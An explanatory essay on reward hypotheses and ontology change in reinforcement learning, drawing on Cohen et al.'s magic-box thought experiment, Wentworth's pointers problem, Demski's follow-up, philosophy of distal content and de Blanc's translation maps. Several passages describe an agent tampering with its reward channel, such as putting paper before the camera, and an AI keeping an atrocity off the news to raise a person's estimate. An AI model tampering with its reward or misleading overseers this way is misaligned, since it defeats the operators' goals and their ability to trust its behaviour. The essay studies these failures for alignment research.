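# Whether a reward hypothesis about the world keeps its target when the agent's world model changes

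## Rewards about the world, rewards about the signal, and models that change

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The people who run the agent usually want something in the outside world, such as a cured patient or a well-kept garden, and they send reward when they get it. The agent doesn't start out knowing what the reward is for, so it has to form a *reward hypothesis*, a guess about what determines the reward it receives. Reward might depend on a feature of the outside world or on the signal that reports that feature. A hypothesis about the world carries an extra difficulty because the agent has to state it in terms of the objects and properties it currently takes the world to contain, and it revises that list as it learns.

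### The magic box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a thought experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. Michael Cohen explains it at length in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. Nobody can build such a box, but Cohen assumes it exists so that any remaining problem can't come from measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the display, and a character-recognition program reads the number from the image and sends it to the agent's computer as its reward. The agent learns how its actions affect the number and picks actions that raise it.

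What should the agent conclude about where reward comes from? It could conclude that reward equals the number the box displays. Cohen calls this the *distal* hypothesis, because the box is far from the agent's own computation. Or it could conclude that reward equals the number the camera sees. That is a *proximal* hypothesis, one about the *reward channel*, the physical chain that carries the reward to the agent. (The words come from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content.)

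Let *b* be the number on the box and *c* the number the camera records. Reward is *b* on the distal hypothesis and *c* on the proximal one. If nothing has disturbed the setup, *b* = *c* at every past moment, so both hypotheses fit every past reward. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds between them stay where they were before the agent saw any data, however many undisturbed readings it collects. Any preference the agent has between them must come from its starting biases, such as a bias toward hypotheses that are easy to represent. Cohen remarks that the proximal hypothesis becomes easier to represent once the agent has to model cameras and computers anyway.

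To tell the distal and proximal hypotheses apart, the agent has to make *b* and *c* differ. In the test Cohen describes, the agent puts a piece of paper with another number on it between the box and the camera. Say the box displays 0.4 and the paper has 0.9 written on it. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal one predicts 0.9. The camera sees the paper, so the agent receives 0.9. From then on, past rewards no longer all match the number on the box, as Cohen and Hutter note in their article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

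Reward physically runs through the camera, so any experiment that makes the box and camera disagree will favour the camera. But reward might instead equal the number that travels down a certain wire after character recognition, or the value in a certain memory cell. The test with the paper doesn't distinguish these candidates from the camera, since the wire and the cell carried 0.9 as well. Feeding a false number into the wire would refute the camera hypothesis just as the paper refuted the box. Similar tests could rule out each candidate until only the reward as it finally arrives is left, because every observation the agent makes of its reward is an observation of that. The abstract's conclusion is therefore that an agent may decide that the sending of the reward itself pleased its operators, and "no observation can refute that".

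One of the interviewers proposed staging the paper trick a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that telling the agent also requires a signal, such as a button that the operator presses. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "reward is the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which is more complicated but still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen did think it was worth finding out whether enough interventions like this could make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent would never consider it.

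The distal hypothesis can be rescued in the same way. The experiment refutes the claim that reward always equals the number on the box, but not the looser claim that reward follows the box except when something blocks the camera's view. The experiment therefore changes how complex each hypothesis must be to fit the data, but it leaves the agent with what Cohen and colleagues call a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal".

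### World models, latent variables and ontologies

An agent receives a stream of pixels and numbers, and it has to infer that the box and the camera exist, which the discussion so far has taken for granted. Its *world model* is its learned account of what states there are, how they change and what the agent will observe. A *latent variable* is a quantity that the agent infers from its observations but doesn't observe directly. The *ontology* is the set of states, objects and features that the world model uses to describe the world.

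Dreamer, a widely used family of reinforcement learning agents, plans over a latent state rather than raw camera images. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that Dreamer infers this state from the current observation and a running summary of the past, because one observation seldom shows everything that matters. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which proposes a variant, lists the system's parts: a sequence model that updates the running summary *h*, a dynamics predictor that predicts the latent state *z* from *h*, and a reward predictor that estimates the expected reward from *h* and *z*. Training pushes the predicted rewards toward the rewards received, but it doesn't label any component of *z* as "box" or "camera". If the box and the camera have always agreed, the reward predictor may be using either one or a blend of both, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

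Reward hypotheses in general can be split the way Dreamer separates its model from its reward predictor. A reward hypothesis is a pair (M, R), where M is a world model with a set of states S, and R is a function that gives each state in S a number. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) likewise treats an agent's goals as a function from the states of its "model, or ontology" to the real numbers. In the magic-box world, a state can be just the pair (*b*, *c*). The distal hypothesis is R(*b*, *c*) = *b*, and the proximal one is R(*b*, *c*) = *c*. These are different functions, but they agree whenever *b* = *c*, which is always true in an undisturbed history.

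In a cruder model, a state is a single quantity *n*, "the number". The only natural hypothesis is then R(*n*) = *n*, which is neither distal nor proximal, because the model can't describe a world where the box and the camera give different numbers. The agent can distinguish distal from proximal hypotheses only once its ontology becomes finer, and its old R doesn't specify which of the two new quantities matters.

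### How an ontology changes

Most learning doesn't change the ontology. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* You think your friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with probability 2/12 and a conservative with probability 7/12. Then you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, and the standard rule changes your probabilities to 3/5, 2/5 and 0. Only the probabilities of the three possibilities have changed. This kind of learning doesn't harm a reward function, because an agent's expected reward is the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s*) × R(*s*), and new evidence changes P but not R.

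Suppose instead that you learn a new concept, *leftist*. Your old probabilities contain no entry for it. An *ontology change* like this one changes the set of states itself, which leaves a gap in both P and R. There is no agreed way to fill the gap even for P. Pettigrew applies the usual arguments for the standard rule to cases of growing awareness and finds that they support several conflicting norms, some too weak and some too strong.

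Adding a possibility at least leaves the old entries in place. Three other changes affect a feature that R already depends on, and some do more damage than others.

**The feature gets finer.** Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent learns about neutrons and finds that "carbon atom" covers several isotopes. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12 but forms the same chemical bonds, which raises the question of whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. This change is a *refinement*, meaning that every new state falls under exactly one old state. The agent can therefore default to giving each new state the value of the old state it came from, but it doesn't have to. Arbital compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons, where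 learning what minds are made of opens a choice that didn't arise under the old category.

**The features get regrouped.** After Copernicus, the word "planet" came to include the earth and exclude the sun, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Suppose an observatory robot's R gives 1 whenever its telescope points at a planet. In the new astronomy, the old class contains some of the planets plus one star, so it isn't a union of new classes. Inheritance fails because some planets in the new sense used to earn reward and one, the earth, didn't. The robot could keep a list of the individual bodies that used to count, including the sun. That would work for those bodies, but it wouldn't include a planet around another star.

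**The feature turns out not to exist.** The philosopher Paul Feyerabend held that in the most radical scientific changes the old concepts end up with "zero extension", meaning that according to the new theory they apply to nothing. Suppose the diamond agent's R counts only carbon atoms that are basic constituents of the world, with no parts. After the discovery of nuclear physics, no state in the best model contains any. R then gives the same value everywhere and no longer favours one action over another, except in whatever unlikely worlds the agent hasn't ruled out. Arbital gives an extreme example of this exception. An agent that can consider only worlds made of classical atoms will explain quantum experiments by positing a giant computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. It will then try to make diamonds in the universe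 outside the simulation. The common-sense alternative is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom "really" is a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it.

The two carbon cases start from nearly the same discovery, that atoms have parts. Whether this discovery splits a feature or eliminates it depends on how R picked out the feature. An agent with a learned R may never have needed to make that precise.

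### Staying anchored

A reward hypothesis is *anchored* if, after an ontology change, it still assigns reward to the same situations in the world, including those where the signal doesn't match the feature. The definition refers to situations in the world because the agent's descriptions of them will change. An anchored diamond agent keeps valuing the same lumps of matter, however its new physics describes them, and an anchored observatory robot keeps pointing its telescope at the sun. Anchoring only means that the hypothesis keeps its target, which may have been a poor one from the start.

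The clause about feature and signal coming apart does most of the work. Arbital's *Environmental goals* has a plain example. The operators want an apricot on a plate. The agent gets a video feed of the room and a reward signal from a human observer, who presses a button on seeing an apricot there. Compare a hypothesis about the apricot with one about the button:

| Situation | Reward if the apricot matters | Reward if the button matters |
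|---|---|---|
| Real apricot, observer presses | 1 | 1 |
| Empty plate, no press | 0 | 0 |
| Fake apricot, observer presses | 0 | 1 |
| Real apricot, observer out of the room | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent's ontology changes, and someone checks its new hypothesis against only the top two rows. The hypothesis will pass whether its target is still the apricot or has become the button. Ordinary experience consists almost entirely of those two rows, so a long record of good behaviour after the change is weak evidence of anchoring.

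Arbital also sketches a toy version, which nobody had run when the page was written. The environment has latent variables E₁ to Eₙ, and E₁ is the apricot. During training, a limit on the agent's actions keeps the later variables at zero, and while they stay there, reward equals E₁. Once the limit is removed, some non-zero settings of the later variables yield reward more easily, without an apricot. An agent could perform perfectly in training and still hold either hypothesis, and the difference would appear only once it could reach the bottom half of the table.

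R takes states of the old model as its inputs. The agent now has a new model with new states, and something has to settle what R would be for each of them. De Blanc calls this predicament an ontological crisis. The agent can redescribe its past rewards in the new vocabulary, but they come from situations where feature and signal agreed, so they fit a continuation that follows the feature and one that follows the signal equally well. A hypothesis about the reward as it arrives at the agent also has an advantage, because that reward is an input, and de Blanc points out that the set of possible inputs is one part of an ontology that doesn't change. Such a hypothesis needs no translation, even though "camera" and "wire" are terms of the world model and can change, as "planet" did. What fixes the value of a hypothesis about the box, the diamond or the apricot, which does have to be translated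 into the new vocabulary?

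## What a reward hypothesis about the world refers to

A diamond agent's reward function takes carbon atoms as inputs, but the agent has only inferred carbon atoms, never observed them. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values work the same way. People care about trees, cars and one another, all of which they infer from light and sound. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to know what such inferred things correspond to outside the model that contains them.

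### Valuing what one can't observe

Wentworth uses a textbook agent as a stand-in for a human. Its world model is a causal graph, which is a set of variables X with arrows showing which ones influence which. A utility function *u* gives a number to each complete setting of the variables, and the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(X) | do(*a*)],

the average utility it expects if it performs *a* itself. Most of the variables in X are latent. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of the tree, so the agent's observations don't settle the value of *u*.

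The agent cares about X itself, since *u* is a function of X, and the formula takes an expectation over the agent's beliefs only because the agent doesn't know X. Similarly, if a friend went missing ten years ago, you may want that friend to be living a happy life somewhere. A forged letter with good news would make you more confident that your friend is happy without making your friend's life any better.

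Wentworth's main example of this gap is a hidden atrocity. An AI tries to learn what a person values by showing them pictures from several possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures probably don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a similar world without one. Occasionally a picture does show a mass grave, usually in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people object to mass graves appearing on the news.

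An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the person's utility is −1 if an atrocity is happening and 0 if not. The person thinks there is a 10% chance of an atrocity, and that the news reports 80% of atrocities and never reports a false one. After a news report, the person is certain and scores the world at −1. Without a report, the probability of an atrocity is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.02, so the score is about −0.02. If an atrocity is happening, an AI that maximises the person's score can raise it from −1 to about −0.02 by keeping the atrocity off the news, as long as the person doesn't suspect censorship, while the actual utility stays at −1.

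Wentworth grants that asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would work if the person had an accurate world model and unlimited computing power. But real people can't trace all the effects of an action, and their models may be wrong. Some actions can't be represented in their models at all. For example, a premodern thinker couldn't have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering.

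Watching what people do doesn't reveal everything they value, because people also care about strangers they will never meet. An example from the discussion of Abram Demski's follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), shows how an agent can value something without thinking about it. Suppose *u* is a sum of terms *f*(Xᵢ), one for each person in the world, and the agent's available actions affect only X₃. The agent can then choose well by comparing *f*(X₃) across its options and ignoring the rest of the sum. An observer therefore couldn't recover the terms the agent can't affect from its choices, even if the agent were perfectly rational.

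There is a fact about whether the stranger is happy, but a person can also value something that doesn't exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and wants this to be true and not just to seem true. "Happiness of ghosts" can be a good variable in that person's model, with an arrow from burning incense and an arrow to good luck. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to it. Wentworth even says it is a type error to talk of one's values "actually being satisfied", because the things one values are defined only inside one's model.

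Wentworth doesn't think every latent variable is in this position, though. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs in many places. Examining one tree tells you something about others, and an alien with a very different world model could notice that too. (His later work on natural latents tries to make this idea precise.) The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a given latent variable, if any do, and to say what "correspond" means.

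Until someone solves this problem, an AI that wants to help a person has to plan with either the person's model or its own. The person's model includes the variables the person cares about but predicts the world badly. The AI's model predicts better but may lack those variables. Improving the person's model doesn't obviously help, because we normally judge a model by how well it predicts observations, which doesn't measure how well it estimates something like the happiness of ghosts.

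### One agent with two models

The same problem arises within a single agent when its earlier world model takes the place of the person's and its later model takes the place of the AI's. Suppose the agent has a reward hypothesis (M, R) and has just replaced M with a better model M′. It can plan with M, which defines R but predicts poorly, or with M′, which predicts well but leaves R undefined. De Blanc described this single-agent version as an ontological crisis nine years before Wentworth's essay.

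The biggest difference is that an agent that kept a copy of its old model can inspect it directly, whereas Wentworth assumes that the AI sees only the person's behaviour and perhaps the physical system underneath. The agent can look up R for any old state, and it can feed the old model any stream of observations and see what that model infers. It could read a term for a stranger's happiness even though that term never shows up in behaviour. This is easier with a hand-written model than with a learned one like Dreamer's, whose latent states have no labels.

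The agent's reward hypothesis becomes proximal if the agent feeds its current observations to the copy of the old model and puts the inferred value of the latent variable into R. This method always produces an answer, but the answer is the old model's estimate, so the agent is in the same position as the AI that keeps atrocities off the news. Suppose that the old model couldn't tell a wax apricot from a real one and the new model can. If the agent scores its plans by what the old model would infer from the video feed, it will score a wax apricot as highly as a real one, even though its new model shows that the plate holds wax. Its reward hypothesis was about fruit and is now about images that the old model classifies as fruit, even if the agent still calls the variable "apricot".

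The agent can find out what R was by reading the old model, but this doesn't establish what in M′ corresponds to the old variable. Wentworth considers finding that correspondence the conceptually hard part.

A reward hypothesis also differs from a person's values in that it is a guess about what determines reward, while a person's values don't have to be a theory of anything. If the agent explained the rewards it received by something that turns out not to exist, something else must have caused them. The agent therefore has a reason to look for a replacement, and a record of past rewards to check candidates against. Unfortunately, the reward channel is always one of the candidates, and it fits that record perfectly.

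### Depression and the ghosts of ancestors

Demski noticed that people discussing Wentworth's essay had different problems in mind, and distinguished five. Some get easier when both models belong to the same agent.

| Problem | Between a person and an AI | Between an agent's old and new models |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values: what would it mean to evaluate the world better than one can? | People can't evaluate whole worlds | The old model has the same limits |
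| Compressed pointers: how can a little information direct a system to a large set of values? | Nobody can write human values down in full | The agent can copy the old model whole |
| Identifiability: can the data settle what the values are? | Behaviour fits too many utility functions | The agent can read R, but past rewards fit other functions equally well |
| Ontology mismatch: what if the values use terms that the other model lacks? | The AI may have no such variable | The new model may have no such variable |
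| Wireheading and manipulation: what if changing the standard is easier than meeting it? | The AI may change what people want | The agent may interfere with its own reward |

Demski thinks Wentworth mainly had ontology mismatch in mind, and this problem remains the same when the setting changes. Demski's example is depression. We often talk as if depression were a hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them.

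Including the hidden condition in a model is still useful when it gives a shorter description that fits about as well. Describing every possible pattern of dependence among five symptoms, each present or absent, takes 31 probabilities (2⁵ − 1). If one hidden yes-or-no variable accounts for all the correlations, 11 are enough, one for the hidden variable and two for each symptom. But the hidden variable adds a sixth fact to the model, which could in principle vary while the five symptoms stayed the same. An agent can come to value that fact even though it added the variable only to shorten the description. In its old model, someone without symptoms might still be depressed, but a later model that contains only the five symptoms and the links between them has no obvious way to represent that possibility.

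Suppose people want to eliminate depression but can't grasp the detailed model, while an AI has only the detailed model. The AI might try to convince people that depression is cured, which targets their estimate. Or it might adopt their cruder model, which would make it worse at treating depression. Demski describes Wentworth's alternative as translation, in which the AI finds the most faithful match between the two models and serves the translated values. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should notice this instead of just using the best one available. Demski also finds it unclear why the person being helped should accept the translation as the right standard.

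Demski therefore takes that person's point of view. You might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments to judge how depressed a friend is better than you can, even if you don't share the theory. People could similarly believe that an AI's estimate tracks the true level of depression better than their own does. Demski suggests that AIs should pursue values using models that, according to human beliefs, track the valued things well. The AI's estimate has to correlate with the true value as people conceive of it, because an AI that only had to match people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

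This is a promising answer for humans, who have beliefs about expertise and know that they make mistakes. An agent's old model would need similar beliefs about the models that might replace it. Dreamer's reward predictor has none, and its output doesn't indicate whether a differently organised model would track the same thing better. A model that includes ways of checking things would do somewhat better. If the old model implied that cutting an apricot open exposes a fake, the agent can favour a new model whose judgments match the results of cutting. But the diamond agent's old physics included no test for isotopes, so this method wouldn't help it decide what to do about carbon-14.

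Demski points out that the ghost example poses no problem as it stands, because if there are no ghosts, there are no unhappy ghosts to worry about. Demski therefore imagines a society in which people try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this explains why they should be honest and diligent and not murder their relatives. Even then, learning that ghosts don't exist needn't be a problem if a person's beliefs already determine how they would respond, since an AI could learn that response along with everything else. The hard case is someone who would respond in some way but doesn't trust that response in advance, and would want to think carefully about it first.

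Demski gives such a person three options. They could drop the belief in ghosts and keep the values, so that lying is still bad. They could drop every value they used to explain by ghosts and keep the rest, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could sort through the values, perhaps by asking which ones they would have acquired anyway and which the belief had distorted. The belief in ghosts doesn't determine which option is right.

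One commenter on Demski's essay thought the danger was overstated, because most of a person's values don't take ghosts as an input. Someone who stops believing in ghosts will still protect their family. That seems right about people, and it suggests that the damage is greater when more of R depends on the variable that disappears. A diamond agent values only one feature, so if that feature disappears, nothing else in R can guide it.

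Another commenter observed that if someone burns incense for ghosts that don't exist, other explanations of the habit become relevant, such as conformity or a liking for incense. For a reward learner, these explanations can also affect what it pursues. Suppose an agent has received rewards for burning incense, telling the truth and looking after relatives, and has attributed them all to happy ghosts. It could keep these values and continue doing all three, or sort through them by asking why it was rewarded. That question leads to the people who sent the rewards and to the equipment they used, and Demski's options give the agent no reason to stop tracing the rewards when it reaches the people.

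### Why a state can be about a snake

Cohen's terms come from the problem of distal content, a problem about perception in the philosophy of mind. The problem is to explain why the brain state you have when you see a cow represents the cow and not the cow-shaped pattern on your retina. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* introduces it with a deliberately crude theory, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Cows reliably cause the state, but so do the retinal patterns. Nobody accepts the crude theory, but better theories face the same difficulty.

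Fred Dretske's 1986 chapter "Misrepresentation" tries to explain how a representation can be wrong by using the idea of a function. Feser (2010) illustrates this with a doorbell. If a faulty doorbell rings on its own, we still take the ring to mean that someone pushed the button, because a doorbell's function is to signal that. The ring can therefore be wrong. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske thought living things have natural functions, which come from their biological needs.

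Functions alone don't settle what a state represents. Some marine bacteria have internal magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down, away from surface water with too much oxygen for them. A bar magnet held nearby will send them the wrong way. The evolutionary history fits the description that the bacterium's magnet misrepresented where the safe water is, but it also fits the description that the magnet correctly represented the local magnetic field, which happened to lead somewhere bad. Dretske conceded, as Garson reports, that a creature with only one way of detecting something has no "clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

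The case is different when a creature can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson's kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either puts the rat into the same inner state, *r*. It would be arbitrary to say that *r* represents the snake-shaped image rather than the rattle, or the reverse, since both produce it. The snake is a less arbitrary choice because it is what the image and the rattle have in common.

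A critic can reply that *r* represents "the image or the rattle". Dretske's answer depends on learning. Suppose the rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, so that the smell also produces *r*. The rat may later learn more such associations. If *r* represented the stimuli that produce it, its meaning would change with each new association. For Dretske, then, an open-ended ability to learn new ways of detecting an object gives a state a stable content, and the only content that stays stable is the distal one, here the snake.

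Dretske allowed that at any single moment, *r* might also have the list as its content. Garson thinks Dretske conceded too much. The learning mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs it picks up, and no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to that particular list, so on Garson's version *r* never represents the list.

*Naturalizing Semantics*, a paper on Dretske and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, disputes this argument, saying that learning and time-invariant meaning don't show that misrepresentation is possible under the laws of nature. One can also describe the stimuli in a way that never changes, for example as "some stimulus that learning has linked to *r*". On that description, a rat that has learned to fear a harmless smell makes no mistake when it smells it. Defenders can answer that the learning mechanism helped the rat's ancestors survive because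 it picked up signs of snakes. But Karen Neander, whose work develops this kind of theory, held that if evolution selects a system for doing one thing by means of another, it selects the system for both. The rat's ancestors avoided snakes by responding to stimuli, so on her view the mechanism was selected for responding to stimuli as well as for avoiding snakes.

Neander offered a different way to choose the content. A retinal image of a worm carries information about the worm, but not the reverse, so the worm is the content. Peter Schulte found that this rule could pick something too far back in the causal chain. If some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at the red ones because toads need potassium, then the redness carries information about the potassium. Neander's rule could therefore make the toad's state represent a hidden chemical property, although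 Neander wanted perception to represent visible ones.

Schulte's own solution (2018) relies on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to keep track of a stable property while the stimulus varies. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* repeats Schulte's example of a toad looking at a long, thin object 1 cm high. The object covers 2° of the toad's visual field when it is far away and 32° when it is very close, yet the same brain cells respond. The object is present every time, although the retinal pattern varies. A long list of retinal patterns joined by "or" would also cover every case, so Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural cause, meaning the one least like such a list. Garson considers this rule ad hoc and prefers Dretske's appeal to learning, which gets the same result from a fact about how some animals learn.

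Balthazar objects that constancy itself may depend on something proximal that doesn't vary. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light falling on it, and a grey one next to it reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, the eye receives 6 from the white surface and 3 from the grey one. If the light drops to 3, the eye receives 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system can still see the white surface as white by treating the brightest patch in view as white. Being the brightest patch is a single property of the light at the eye, present in both cases, rather than a list of alternatives joined by "or". But if light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and 9 on the grey, the eye receives 3 and 4.5, and the system sees the grey surface as white. Its perception follows the pattern of light rather than the surface. Balthazar's system is far simpler than a real eye and brain, but leading models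 of colour constancy also work from features of the incoming light. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, likewise find that newer information-based theories still assign content to the wrong link in the causal chain.

### When reward has only one route

Dretske's argument helps a good deal in establishing what an agent's concepts refer to, but less in working out what its reward depends on. An agent may learn about apricots from images, weights, delivery notes and things people tell it, and it can keep adding new sources. By Dretske's argument, its apricot variable is therefore about apricots. The same reasoning applies to its variable for the button, which it can learn about in just as many ways. Both variables refer to things in the world, and the argument doesn't determine which of them belongs in R.

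Reward usually arrives as one number on one input, so the agent resembles the bacterium more than the rat. Balthazar describes an evolutionary case that fits the agent even better. Suppose a species has a visual system that could cope with changing light, but the light in its environment never changes. A given object then always produces the same stimulus, and both are present whenever the animal's inner state occurs. Nothing in the animal's history favours the object over the stimulus as what the state represents, and the unused ability to cope with other light makes no difference. Balthazar calls this only a minor complaint against Schulte, but it is the normal case for reward, because in training the number on the magic box always reaches the agent through the camera, even if the agent could find out what the box displays in other ways.

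Operators could try to supply the missing variety by sending reward through a button one week, a scale under the plate the next and a chemical sensor after that, and by continuing to add new devices. The hypothesis that reward depends on the button would then fail in ordinary training, without any tampering. A hypothesis that joined the devices with "or" would grow longer with each new device, as the rat's list of stimuli did.

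But all these routes end at the same place, the number in the agent's memory that its learning algorithm treats as reward. The rat's routes also meet, at *r*, but *r* doesn't cause itself, so nobody proposes that *r* represents *r*. The agent, however, is asking what its reward depends on, and the stored number is a possible answer. That number sits in a physical device that the agent can model and perhaps alter. When operators add a route, "reward depends on the apricot" and "reward depends on the number in memory" both stay the same. Dretske's argument works by finding the one description that doesn't change as the routes multiply, but for reward there are two such descriptions.

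Schulte's preference for natural causes doesn't reliably break this tie either. Its closest counterpart in a learning agent is a bias toward simple hypotheses, which can favour the hypothesis about the world. On Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis with a planet, a computer on it and a program that evaluates chess games, so the chess program would never test the more complicated one. But the simpler hypothesis has that advantage only if the agent's ontology leaves out computers, and an agent that works in the outside world needs an ontology that includes them.

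When a piece of paper hides the magic box from the camera, the operators can call the resulting reward a false reading because they built the channel to report the box. Like the doorbell, the channel has the function that people gave it. Cohen and colleagues write of reward becoming decoupled from "its intended referent", and the operators are the ones who intended that referent. The agent's record contains the reward number but nothing that marks it as an error.

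Demski thinks operators might supply such marks by giving feedback on how the agent interprets its reward, as well as on what it does. The hypothesis that reward comes from achieving the task usually predicts the rewards slightly less accurately than one about the channel, but this feedback, or a strong initial bias, could make up the difference. Demski adds that the agent would have to treat all feedback as a proxy, including feedback about interpretation. Otherwise the agent could make the feedback about interpretation its new target, as Cohen's agent does with the button that cancels a reward.

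A reward hypothesis can be about the outside world and still leave its target open. Garson separates the problem of distal content from what philosophers call the vertical problem, which is about *which property* of the distal object a state represents. Even if the toad's state is about the worm, it might represent the worm as a worm, as food, or as something small and elongated that moves in the direction of its length. As Balthazar describes it, Neander decides between these by finding objects that have some of the properties but not others. A strip of cardboard moving lengthwise sets off the toad's cells, and food of the wrong shape doesn't, so the cells respond to shape and movement. The same test for the diamond agent would be to put a carbon-14 diamond in front of it and see whether reward arrives. If nobody did that during training, the agent can be certain that its reward depends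 on the stones and still not know whether a carbon-14 diamond counts.

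## Carrying a reward function from an old model into a new one

Even if its past rewards don't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts, the diamond agent has to assign the stone a reward before it can plan. It still has the old reward function R, so it could look for a *translation map* φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. It would then value a new state s′ at R(φ(s′)), and this combined function is usually written R∘φ.

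### When every new state has one old state

In a refinement, φ maps each new state to an old one by dropping the new detail, so R∘φ gives every new state a definite reward. For example, φ sends both "carbon-12 diamond" and "carbon-14 diamond" to "diamond", and R∘φ gives both the value of a diamond.

An agent also has to know what its actions lead to. Suppose the old model had the dynamics right at its own level of detail. That is, for any new state s′ and any action, the chance of landing in a new state that φ maps to the old state *t* equals the chance the old model gave for moving from φ(s′) to *t*. The sequence of old states then follows the old model exactly, so any fixed series of actions has the same expected reward in both models.

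The isotopes don't quite meet this condition. Carbon-14 is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen, so a carbon-14 diamond doesn't last as long as the old model predicted. R∘φ gives carbon-12 and carbon-14 diamonds the same value today, but an agent that cares about the future will prefer to build with carbon-12.

Inheriting old values can look odd even in a clean refinement. Suppose an agent lives on a line with ten positions, 0 to 9, and its reward is its position. It then learns that the line has a hundred positions, ten under each old one. R∘φ gives positions 70 to 79 a reward of 7 and position 80 a reward of 8, so the agent gains nothing by walking from 70 to 79 and then gains 1 by stepping to 80. Dividing the new position by ten would give a smooth scale instead. The smooth scale is better if the reward was for distance travelled, and the steps are right if it was for reaching numbered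 bays, but R doesn't specify which it was for.

A translation map also can't help when the states stay the same but their significance changes. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes changes in granularity, where a model becomes more or less detailed, from changes in context, such as a move from a culture where pointing a finger is harmless to one where it is very insulting. If a tour-guide robot makes that move and its list of states stays the same, the map φ sends every state to itself, and the robot keeps its old reward for pointing.

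### The corridor that grew

Many model changes aren't refinements, or preserve the dynamics only roughly. For these cases, de Blanc proposed a method that works on small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state, and that state produces an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, the new model has T₁ˣ and A₁, and both have the same actions and observations.

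De Blanc's map φ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the new state's reward is the average of the old reward function R under that distribution. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for those names, φ should match each new state to its old counterpart exactly, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to an exact match.

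To find such a φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which needn't be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's prediction for action *x*, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, we should get close to the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

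De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). It is zero when two distributions are the same, and infinite when Q gives no chance to something that P allows. For matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns. The best maps minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The paper prints the two observation terms with an extra map in front, as φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. The matrix sizes don't allow those products in general, and de Blanc's explanation in words matches the version here.)

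De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search from random starting points, which stopped at several different local optima, and kept the best result of ten runs. It gave this φ:

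| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

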